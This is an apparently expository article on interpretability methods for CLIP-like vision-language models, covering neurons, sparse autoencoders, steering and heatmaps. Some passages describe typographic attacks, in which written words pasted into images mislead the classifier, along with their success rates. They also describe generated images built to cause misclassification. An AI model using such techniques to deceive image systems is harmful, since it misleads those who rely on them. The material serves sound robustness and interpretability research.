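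Some neurons link a group of people to something degrading or dangerous. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds strongly to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Examining the neurons alone can't establish how much the captions are responsible for these associations, but the associations are present in the image encoder before a user types any prompt.

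### Written words in the image

Because multimodal neurons respond to pictures of words, writing can change what CLIP makes of an image. The finance neuron responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", and OpenAI got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Goh and colleagues measured how often it works by pasting text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs, using a classifier trained on CLIP's outputs:

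| Added text | Intended wrong category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

"Meow" doesn't name a Siamese cat, so this attack relies on an association rather than a written label. The same attack should work for abstract concepts. A sign reading "Romance" on the wall behind the couple at dinner could raise the score for "romantic" without any change to the couple or the candle. These experiments tested only object categories, so the size of the effect for abstract concepts is unknown.

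The weakness extends beyond the 2021 models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a later benchmark, SCAM, on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 per cent on average.

In vision transformers, information about a written word reaches the image embedding through attention heads, which move information between patches. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong labels on photographs and trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the label at every layer. The classifiers used the class token, an extra list of numbers that the model processes alongside the patches and turns into the image embedding at the end. Information about the object built up gradually. The written label was hard to recover in the early layers, but accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network, to over 99 per cent at the last layer.

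A small number of heads in those later layers concentrated on patches containing text. Hufe and colleagues stopped selected heads, at most a tenth of those in any model, from contributing to the class token. Accuracy on mislabelled photographs rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell by less than 1. When they made the heads draw more on the patches, the attacks became stronger. Changing the heads in either direction changed the output as predicted, which is stronger evidence of what the heads do than a set of images that happen to activate them.

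Text-generating models inherit the problem from their image encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting the encoders' attention heads made several of these models substantially better at answering questions about images with distracting text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports a method that improved object recognition under attack by up to 46.9 per cent across five versions of CLIP, while reducing general accuracy by up to 1 per cent.

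### What a neuron adds to the embedding

A neuron may respond to an image but have little influence on the score. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured this influence for vision transformers in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025).

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total for every patch and for the class token. A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token that reaches the embedding without passing through later layers. In CLIP this effect is nearly the same for every image, so it can't explain why one picture scores higher than another. A neuron's indirect effect, measured by fixing its activation at its average and seeing how the output changes, is also misleading because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for a missing one.

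Gandelsman and colleagues instead followed what a neuron writes to the patches as later attention heads carry it to the class token. They call this the second-order effect. Lightly simplified, it is

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,a_i^{h}(I)\,\big(P\,W^{h}\,w\big)$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$ of image $I$, and $a_i^h(I)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes to that patch when the head updates the class token. The sum runs over all heads in later layers, and over the class token as well as the patches. The vector $w$ is the direction in which the neuron writes, $W^h$ is the fixed transformation that head $h$ applies to it, and $P$ maps the result into the embedding space. If a neuron has an activation of 3 at the candle flame and a fifth of a head's attention goes to that patch, the neuron adds 0.6 times the vector in brackets to the embedding through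 that head. If no later head attends to the flame, this activation adds nothing by this route.

In a 12-layer CLIP model, the second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10. Replacing the layer 9 effects with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Replacing that layer's activations with their averages reduced accuracy only to 52.3 per cent, because the rest of the network partly compensated for the change.

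Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of the images. The team showed this by replacing each neuron's contribution with its average. Doing so everywhere except on the images where the contribution was largest barely changed accuracy, but doing so on just the 100 images where it was largest reduced accuracy considerably. However, the test measures accuracy only at choosing between ImageNet's object categories. A neuron that slightly shifted the score for "romantic" on every indoor photograph could appear to have no effect on this test, so the 2 per cent figure may not apply to moods.

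A neuron's second-order effect points in roughly the same direction for every image and varies mainly in strength. Since text embeddings lie in the same space, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate each direction as a weighted sum of word embeddings. The top words for one neuron were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which share a winter theme. Another neuron had "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images included both cars and boats. These words are only part of each description, because it took about 128 texts per neuron to come close to the model's original accuracy.

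The team tested whether the overlaps matter by using them to fool the model. They looked for words that shared neurons with a wrong category, then had an image generator draw the things those words named together with the correct object. Of 100 pictures of dogs made this way, CLIP classified 22.7 on average as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from randomly chosen neurons. In four other tasks, between 5 and 8 per cent of the images fooled the model. The shared neurons therefore influence classification, but usually not enough to change the result. The method leaves out some of what neurons do, such as changing where later heads attend or affecting other neurons.

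### What a neuron's label establishes

A label such as "happiness neuron" usually starts as a description of the images that activate the neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why fitting those images is too weak a test of the label. Its example is a neuron that activates for pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, the overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

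| Label | Activating pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the three pictures that activate a neuron can't tell whether its label should be "pet" or "animal", because both fit all three. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels and found that only five reliably penalised both overly broad and overly narrow labels.

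If a neuron's top images all show candlelit dinners, the labels "romantic", "candle" and "dim light" fit equally well. Choosing between them requires images that separate the three, such as a marriage proposal on a sunny beach and a kitchen during a power cut. The label "beautiful" is also hard to test because people disagree about which images fit it. A common procedure, formalised by Oikarinen and colleagues, counts a concept as present when at least half the raters say so. This produces a definite score for the label by discarding the disagreement that makes the word subjective.

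A label that passes this test still describes only what activates the neuron. The neuron's contribution to the embedding can depend on which attention head processes its output, as Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found in a larger relative of RN50x4 in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. For example, a butterfly neuron paired with one head responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. Reducing each neuron's contribution to a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent when they used one direction for each combination of a neuron and a head.

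Automatic labels for these contributions can also be puzzling. The top images of one neuron showed people, but the words closest to its contribution included "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated". Even the neuron-head combinations sometimes mixed unrelated subjects. Partly for this reason, researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, which replace neurons with a much larger set of learned directions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied these autoencoders to every layer of a CLIP model.

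## Splitting an image's embedding into named concepts

The neuron recipe for "intimate" started from a word and looked for the neurons associated with it. Other methods start from an image and try to write its whole embedding as a sum of named directions. The embedding of the dinner photograph, for example, might be a sum of different amounts of "candle", "couple" and "romantic". The directions can come from parts of the model itself, from a list of words, or from a small network trained to find them.

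### Describing attention heads with text

A vision transformer builds its image embedding from the outputs that each layer adds to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the embedding $x$ of an image as a sum over layers $l$, attention heads $h$ and patches $i$. Apart from some rescaling steps, the sum is

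$$x = r + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_i^{l,h}, \qquad c_i^{l,h} = a_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h} z_i^{l}$$

Here $z_i^l$ is the list of numbers for patch $i$ as it enters layer $l$. As in the formula for second-order effects, $a_i^{l,h}$ is the head's attention to the patch, $W^{l,h}$ is its fixed transformation and $P$ is the map into the embedding space. The remainder $r$ is everything that reaches the class token by routes other than attention. Summing the terms for one head gives that head's contribution to the embedding, and summing them for one patch gives the patch's contribution, which can be used to make a heatmap.

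Most of the sum has little effect on classification. In a 24-layer CLIP model, the team replaced the contributions of all layers except the attention layers with their ImageNet averages, and accuracy fell only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Doing the same to the attention layers made little difference until the team reached the last four, which have 64 heads in total.

To describe those heads, the team wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. Its inputs are one head's contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ to the embeddings of $K$ images, and a pool of candidate descriptions with text embeddings $y_t$. It proceeds as follows:

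1. Multiply every description's embedding with every contribution, which gives each description a score on each image.
2. Pick the description whose scores vary most from image to image, meaning the one with the largest $\mathrm{Var}_k(y_t \cdot c_k)$.
3. Subtract from the contributions, and from the other descriptions, everything that lies along the chosen direction.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, 60 per head in the main experiment.

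The algorithm selects for variation because a head that added the same thing to every picture would not help tell them apart. When the team kept only the part of each head's contribution that its 60 descriptions could express, and replaced the rest with its average, accuracy was still 72.8 per cent. Random directions did worse than descriptions at every list length the team tried.

Some of the lists have an obvious theme. One head's list includes "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and others cover colours, letters or the number of things in the picture. The lists that include moods are less consistent. One begins with "contemplative urban view", "Photograph revealing frustration" and "Celebratory atmosphere", which is close to a theme. Another has "Grumpy facial expression" between "Energetic children" and "Intricate ceramic patterns". The list for a head in the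 last layer includes "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance", which are vague enough to fit almost any picture.

The pool of descriptions may be partly responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote the 3,498 candidates from a prompt whose examples included "A photo that presents anger". The researchers then asked it for more descriptions of patterns they had noticed, such as colours, so the pool contained plenty of good descriptions for a colour head. TextSpan picks the best description available, even if none fits well. Gandelsman and colleagues also suggest that some heads have no coherent role, or have one only in combination with other heads.

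The labels were useful in one practical test. The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The team used the descriptions to find the heads associated with location and replaced their contributions with averages. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Replacing the contributions of ten random heads instead gave at most 57.7 per cent in five attempts. In a larger model, accuracy rose only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent. A label like "Celebratory atmosphere" would need a similar test before anyone relied on it.

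### SpLiCE and the dinner photograph

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, split up CLIP's final image embedding without working on the model's internal parts. Their dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M's captions, after they removed obscene material and near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into an embedding.

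Because of the modality gap, image embeddings can't be sums of raw text embeddings with positive weights. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescales all of them to length 1. If $z$ is the resulting image embedding and the columns of $C$ are the resulting word embeddings, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that solve

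$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k$$

The left-hand term measures how far the weighted sum of word embeddings is from the image embedding. The other term penalizes weight, so most words get none. The output is a list of words with positive weights, typically 5 to 20 per image.

The method excludes negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even when a word has an opposite, CLIP doesn't represent that opposite as the negative of the word's embedding. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas a vector and its negative have a cosine of −1. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding even less than replacing the word with its antonym.

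At the solution, every word in the sum has a similarity of exactly $\lambda$ with the remainder $z - Cw$, and no other word has more. This makes small cases solvable by hand. Suppose the dictionary contains only "candle", "couple" and "romantic". "Candle" and "couple" are at right angles, and "romantic" has a cosine of 0.5 with each. Let the dinner photograph have similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.75 with the three words, and let $\lambda$ be 0.1. All these numbers are invented, and the similarities are larger than real ones. The weights then have to satisfy

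$$w_{\text{candle}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{romantic}} = 0.60$$
$$w_{\text{couple}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{romantic}} = 0.50$$
$$0.5\,w_{\text{candle}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{couple}} + w_{\text{romantic}} = 0.65$$

The table gives the solution, along with what happens if "candle" is missing from the dictionary.

| Word | Similarity with the dinner | Weight, all three words | Weight, without "candle" |
|---|---|---|---|
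| candle | 0.70 | 0.50 | |
| couple | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| romantic | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

"Romantic" has the highest similarity but the lowest weight, because "candle" and "couple" already account for most of what it has in common with the picture. The weight measures what a word adds to the other words in the sum, so a word with a small weight can still be strongly associated with the picture.

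The same effect may explain a pattern in the real decompositions. Across several datasets, SpLiCE returned mostly nouns, and the few adjectives and verbs had small weights. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns replace them, since "lemon" is a shorter way to encode "yellow" and "fruit". This is a serious drawback for studying moods, because SpLiCE could give "romantic" no weight if the dictionary also contains "candlelit dinner", even if CLIP gives "romantic" a high score.

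Taking "candle" out of the example raises the weight of "romantic" from 0.20 to 0.53, although the photograph and the model haven't changed. The cosine between the weighted sum and the image falls from 0.93 to 0.79, so the fit is worse, but someone who reads only the words won't notice. SpLiCE also returns words for almost any input, because a dictionary of 15,000 entries nearly always contains one whose similarity exceeds $\lambda$. Decomposing the average image embedding, which belongs to no particular picture, gave "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words make some sense, but SpLiCE would have returned a list even if they didn't.

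Rebuilding each image's embedding from 20 to 35 words lowered zero-shot accuracy from 67 to 66 per cent on SUN397, a test of scene recognition, and from 92 to 83 per cent on VOC 2007, a set of everyday objects. The rebuilt embeddings were still not very close to the originals, and often no closer than ones built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe the missing part is mostly meaningless noise, and their accuracy tests support this for objects and scenes. But any aspect of a picture's mood that no short phrase expresses would also be missing, and those tests wouldn't detect the loss.

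### Learning the directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a word list. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions, and it learns the directions from a large number of embeddings. In its simplest form, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} a + b = b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

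The encoder turns the embedding $x$ into a much longer list $a$, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up the directions $d_k$, the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its entry in $a$. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. A direction together with its entry in $a$ is called a feature. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k$, which is similar to SpLiCE's objective, except that training also adjusts the directions. Many recent versions replace the penalty on $a$ with a rule that keeps only its largest entries.

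This procedure doesn't name the features, so researchers usually name each one based on the images that activate it most, as they do with neurons. They hope features are easier to name than neurons because each feature should respond to only one kind of thing.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on CLIP with the ImageNet photographs. They scored every neuron and feature by how similar the images that activate it are. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images activate the neuron or feature strongly. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a separate model trained only on images. The best original neuron in each layer they studied scored 0.01. The best feature of an autoencoder with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.86,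 depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many units, the best feature scored 1.00.

These figures describe only the single best feature. In one autoencoder no wider than the original layer, about 90 per cent of features scored better than the original neurons. Typical scores improved as the autoencoders widened to four times the original layer and then declined, though the number of high-scoring features kept growing. The autoencoder also lost information. With about 20 active features per image, it reproduced 67 per cent of the variance in the embeddings.

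The team also checked the score against people's judgements. Across 1,000 questions, 71 participants saw the top images of two features and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from 56 per cent when the two scores were nearly equal to 94 per cent when they differed most.

Both the score and the question favor images that look alike, which works well for subjects like koalas and ice hockey, two of the top scorers. A good feature for "romantic" should respond to a candlelit dinner, a proposal on a beach and a love letter, but it would probably score low because those images look so different. A feature that responded only to candlelit tables would score higher. The measure can therefore show that autoencoders separate visible things better than neurons do, but it works poorly for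 finding features for abstract concepts.

### Rare features change when the autoencoder is retrained

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same embeddings can give two different dictionaries. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. For each of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2), they trained autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions from the COCO dataset. They repeated the training five times for SigLIP 2, with 4,096 features each time. They then paired the features of two runs so that their directions matched as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs.

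The average was only 0.16, but it rose to 0.92 when the team compared only the 512 most used features, which accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation. The common features also stayed much the same when the team changed the ratio of images to captions in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5.

The common features stand for concepts such as "red" or "two women". The rare ones include coherent subjects such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". Features for romance may well be rare too, at least in a collection of everyday scenes. If so, the presence or absence of one in a single autoencoder would be weak evidence about whether SigLIP 2 relies on that direction. One safeguard is to train several autoencoders and check whether the feature recurs. Using a collection with more wedding and anniversary pictures might also help by making the feature more common.

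In all four models, nearly all of the activation belonged to features that respond almost only to images or almost only to text, which is surprising in a space designed for comparing the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many of these features point in directions that barely distinguish images from text. Because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest activations, a feature that images activate slightly more strongly can end up responding almost only to images. Image features can still be related to caption features. For instance, a feature for pictures of surfboards pointed in a similar direction to several features for captions about surfing, and was active together with them.

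The share of one-sided features seems to depend on the autoencoder's training. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed such features without harming performance, which would hardly have been possible if these features always carried nearly all the activation.

### Building sparsity into CLIP's training

Features that respond only to images are hard to name, because no word activates them. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a CLIP model with sparse embeddings from the start. The last layer of each encoder produces 55,296 numbers instead of the usual 768, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The contrastive loss stays the same. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers were active for a typical input, and most features responded to both images and text.

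The model averaged 75.6 per cent accuracy over six classification benchmarks, against 75.1 for an ordinary model trained for comparison. It was somewhat worse at finding the right photograph for a COCO caption. Its first choice was correct 43.7 per cent of the time, against 45.5 for the ordinary model. The team suspects that sparse embeddings concentrate on the main subject of a picture. The wider layer also gives the image encoder 14 per cent more parameters, so the small gain in classification may not come from sparsity.

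Qin and colleagues named the features by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and recording which words activated each feature most. For most features, the top words matched the top images. One feature responded to the word "dog", to photographs and drawings of dogs, and to pictures containing the written word. Another feature was less clear-cut. Its top images showed currency, buildings and food, its top words were mostly names of cities, and the researchers summarized the two lists as "British".

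Some features in Sparse CLIP changed subject completely during training. One responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. These findings may not hold for ordinary CLIP models, which few people can study this way because developers rarely publish intermediate versions.

### Emotion features found with EMOTIC

Most of this research concerns objects, people and places. An exception is *Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, a post on a researcher's personal blog, which looks for emotions in embeddings of 1,152 numbers, the size that a large SigLIP model produces. It uses an existing autoencoder with 262,144 features, trained on 210 million images from Reddit. To connect features with emotions, it averages the feature activations over all images with the same label in EMOTIC, a dataset of about 23,000 images labelled with 26 emotions. This gives one combination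 of features per emotion, which can be compared with any other image.

The strongest features for "peace" were people tanning their legs at the beach, people passed out on couches, black-and-white photographs of older people on benches, priests giving sermons, and bicycles. For "sadness", they were pallbearers carrying the coffins of American veterans, Ghana's dancing pallbearers, obituary photographs, safari animals fighting, and pallbearers in other countries.

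These features are scenes associated with emotions, not emotions themselves, and the author describes them as cultural signifiers with a Western bias. The dancing pallbearers became famous in 2020 as a joke, so for many people their picture has little to do with sadness. It presumably ranks high because it shows a coffin, as other funeral pictures do. Bicycles may appear under "peace" because EMOTIC's peaceful pictures happened to include them.

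According to the post, the combinations predict EMOTIC's labels reasonably well, though not as well as the best specialised systems. The study is informal and uses a single autoencoder, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found features this specific to be unstable. Still, the result fits the earlier account of PMI, in which an abstract word scores high on the kinds of picture that people use it with.

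### A "romance" feature may be a candle feature

As with neurons, top images that all show candlelit dinners fit the names "romance" and "candle" equally well. An autoencoder's training objective is another reason for caution, because it can favor merging the two concepts into one feature. Suppose an embedding contains a candle direction and a romance direction, each of length 1 and at right angles, and a picture has one unit of both. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between them can produce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The merged feature therefore has a lower activation penalty, and under a rule that allows only 20 active features, it takes up one place instead of two.

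Merging "candle" and "romance" into one feature stops being useful when the two often occur apart, because the merged feature would also represent candles lit during a power cut as romantic. So whether the autoencoder learns "candle", "romance" or a mixture depends on the pictures it trains on.

Testing the feature with words, as in Sparse CLIP, may not settle which of the three it is. People use both "candle" and "romantic" in captions of candlelit dinners, and contrastive training associates both words with those pictures, so both could activate the feature. Editing the photograph is a better test. One could replace the candle with a small lamp that gives the same light and leave the couple unchanged, then put the candle back and replace the couple with two people doing their accounts. If only the first change lowers the activation, "candle" is the better name. If both do, the feature needs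 a longer name, such as "couple at a candlelit table".

### What steering adds

Steering experiments change a feature's activation and measure the effect on the output. The simplest ones delete a feature. When Bhalla and colleagues set the SpLiCE weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97 to 96.

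Pach and colleagues also inserted concepts. They placed an autoencoder between the image encoder and the language model of LLaVA, which generates text about images. They gave LLaVA a plain white image, asked for a short love poem, and raised a feature for which the most strongly activating images showed pencils. At moderate strength the poem mentioned attributes of pencils, and at high strength it was only about pencils. When they lowered a "knife" feature below zero, LLaVA described a cutting board with strawberries but left out the knives.

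For a larger test, they asked LLaVA to say in one word what the white image showed, raising each of 1,000 features in turn. They used CLIP to measure how similar each answer was to the feature's top images. The average similarity was 0.259, compared with 0.212 when no feature was raised. By the same measure, ImageNet pictures paired with their correct class names average 0.283, and random pairs average 0.185. So raising a feature usually moves the answer toward what its top images show.

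Qin and colleagues steered a text-generating model built on Sparse CLIP and found that moderate changes to one or two features could replace a "dog" with a "cat" in its answers. Stronger changes to more features often produced abnormally long, broken responses, so an effect that appears only at extreme settings is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary photographs.

Steering could still provide evidence about the supposed romance feature that its top images can't. If raising the feature on a white image made LLaVA write about love and anniversaries, that would support the name "romance", whereas text about wax and wicks would favour "candle". "A candlelit dinner" would leave the question open. Even a clear result would show only which concept the feature is associated with, because Pach and colleagues set the feature to the same value at every patch of the image.

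## How heatmaps are computed for a contrastive model

Raising a feature at every patch shows how it affects the output, but not where in a photograph it matters. Heatmaps are meant to show location, but their colours can represent different quantities. Gradient methods estimate how much the similarity score would change if certain values inside the network changed slightly. Masking methods hide part of the picture and measure how the score changes. Patch-text similarity compares the embedding of each patch with that of the prompt. Feature maps show where a learned feature is active, without using a prompt.

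### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM dates from 2017, when most image models were convolutional networks, and papers on newer methods still use it as a baseline. The last convolutional layer of such a network has many channels, which Goh and colleagues treated as neurons. In RN50x16, a large ResNet version of CLIP, this layer has 3,072 channels, each with an activation at every position of a 12-by-12 grid.

If $A_{k,i}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $i$, $n$ the number of positions and $s$ the similarity score, then

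$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{k,i}}, \qquad H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_{k,i}\Big)$$

The derivative is how much $s$ rises for a small increase in one activation. Averaging it over all positions gives one weight $w_k$ per channel. The map $H$ is the weighted sum of the channels, and ReLU sets its negative values to zero. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the image and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

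Suppose the dinner photograph has only four regions, the network has two channels, and the prompt is "candle". Channel A is active at the candle, and channel B is active everywhere else. The weights, invented for this example, are 0.8 for channel A and −0.2 for channel B.

| Region | Channel A | Channel B | Weighted sum | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| candle | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| woman's face | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
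| man's face | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| dark room | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Only the candle keeps any colour. The other three regions count against "candle", but once negative values are set to zero, they look the same as regions with no effect. Changing the prompt to "romantic" would change the weights but not the channels, so no prompt could colour the faces differently from the dark room in this example. Rescaling turns the 0.8 into 1 and would do the same to 0.008, so a bright spot doesn't mean the score is high.

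The cut removes a lot in real models. In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues found that about 47 per cent of Grad-CAM's weights for RN50x16 were negative across 4,000 random samples. The average map was negative everywhere before the cut.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the model and one backward pass to compute the derivatives. It took 0.21 seconds per image on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

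### Gradient methods for transformers

To use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, one can treat each entry in the patches' lists of numbers as a channel. The choice of layer is less obvious. The patches' final outputs can't be used, because the score depends on the class token and its derivatives with respect to those outputs are zero. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the second-to-last layer for its comparisons. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) tried several layers of a 12-layer model and got the best results from layer 8.

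LeGrad itself uses the derivatives of attention weights instead of activations. In the formula below, $A^l_{h,i,j}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, where a token is either a patch or the class token. The method works as follows:

1. At each layer, average all the tokens and compute the score $s^l$ of this average with the text embedding, as if the network ended there.
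2. Compute the derivative of $s^l$ with respect to every attention weight in the layer, and set negative derivatives to zero.
3. Average over the heads and over the tokens that pay the attention, which leaves one number per patch.
4. Average over the layers and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

With $L$ layers, $m$ heads per layer and $n$ patches, the value of patch $j$ before rescaling is

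$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m(n+1)}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,j}}\right)$$

A patch gets a high value if increasing the attention on it would raise the score. The derivative doesn't directly depend on how much attention the patch already gets, so a patch can be bright even if it gets almost none.

LeGrad needs a small change for SigLIP, which has no class token and instead uses a final attention layer to gather the patches into the image embedding. LeGrad applies this layer to the output of every earlier layer and computes the derivatives of its attention weights. Using many layers adds little time. On ViT-B/16, a 12-layer model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, Bousselham and colleagues measured 96 maps per second for LeGrad and 108 for Grad-CAM.

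Grad-ECLIP takes into account how well each patch's key vector matches the class token's query vector. In the last attention layer, each patch $i$ has a value vector $v_i$, and the attention output for the class token is the sum $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$. If the score is roughly linear in $o$, patch $i$ contributes about $a_i\,(g \cdot v_i)$ to it, where $g$ is the derivative of the score with respect to $o$.

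In practice, nearly all of CLIP's attention goes to a few patches, so a map of these contributions would consist of scattered dots. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace $a_i$ with a looser weight $\lambda_i$. The model computes its attention from the match between a query belonging to the class token and a key belonging to the patch, and $\lambda_i$ is this match rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The map is

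$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c g_c\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the lists. When computing the map, they also run the attention layer with a single head in place of the usual 12, because the separate heads highlighted the surroundings as well as the object. Both changes give cleaner maps, but they also mean that the map no longer describes exactly the calculation that produced the score.

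In 30 photographs, Zhao and colleagues compared their map for an adjective-noun phrase, such as "young horse", with the sum of the maps for the separate words. The average cosine similarity was 0.975. When the adjective didn't fit the picture, such as "white horse" where no horse was white, the similarity was 0.948 and the map mainly highlighted the horses. A map for "romantic dinner" could likewise be mostly a map for "dinner".

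The same formula, applied to the text encoder, gives each word's importance. Among the 1,000 most frequent words in COCO's captions, importance rose with concreteness ($r^2 = 0.32$), and word frequency didn't seem to explain the trend. However, these 1,000 words presumably include many function words, such as "of", which are abstract but carry little meaning of their own. The trend is therefore weak evidence that CLIP gives little weight to a word like "romantic".

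### Hiding parts of the picture

ScoreCAM also adds up channels, but it finds their weights by experiment. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image and multiplies the pixels by it, so that only the parts where the channel is active remain visible. It then scores every masked picture with the prompt, and a softmax over these scores gives the weights:

$$H_i = \sum_k A_{k,i}\;\mathrm{softmax}_k\big(s(x \odot A_k)\big)$$

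Here $x$ is the image and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

In the four-region example, ScoreCAM would score one picture that shows only the candle and another that shows everything else. Suppose the scores for "candle" are 0.25 and 0.20. A softmax of these scores gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49, so the map is almost flat. If the scores are first multiplied by CLIP's scale $t$ of 100, the weights become 0.993 and 0.007, and the candle stands out. The contrast in the map therefore depends on both the picture and the scale.

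ScoreCAM is slow because RN50x16 has to process a masked picture for each of its 3,072 channels. Chen and colleagues developed a faster version, gScoreCAM, which ranks the channels by their average derivative, as in Grad-CAM, and tests only the top 300. The table gives their results for RN50x16, along with those for RISE, which hides random parts of the picture. The three accuracy columns show how often the map led to the right box around an object or, for PartImageNet, around part of one.

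| Method | Forward passes | Seconds per image | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.21 | 38.9% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| RISE | 8,001 | 166.57 | 41.4% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| ScoreCAM | 3,073 | 55.75 | 57.8% | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 7.40 | 56.6% | 20.8% | 16.3% |

Dropping nine-tenths of the channels barely reduced accuracy. Using derivatives to choose which channels to keep helped less than one might expect, since 300 random channels still reached 55.1 per cent on ImageNet-v2 and 18.6 per cent on COCO. On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, gScoreCAM did slightly worse than an existing attention-based method.

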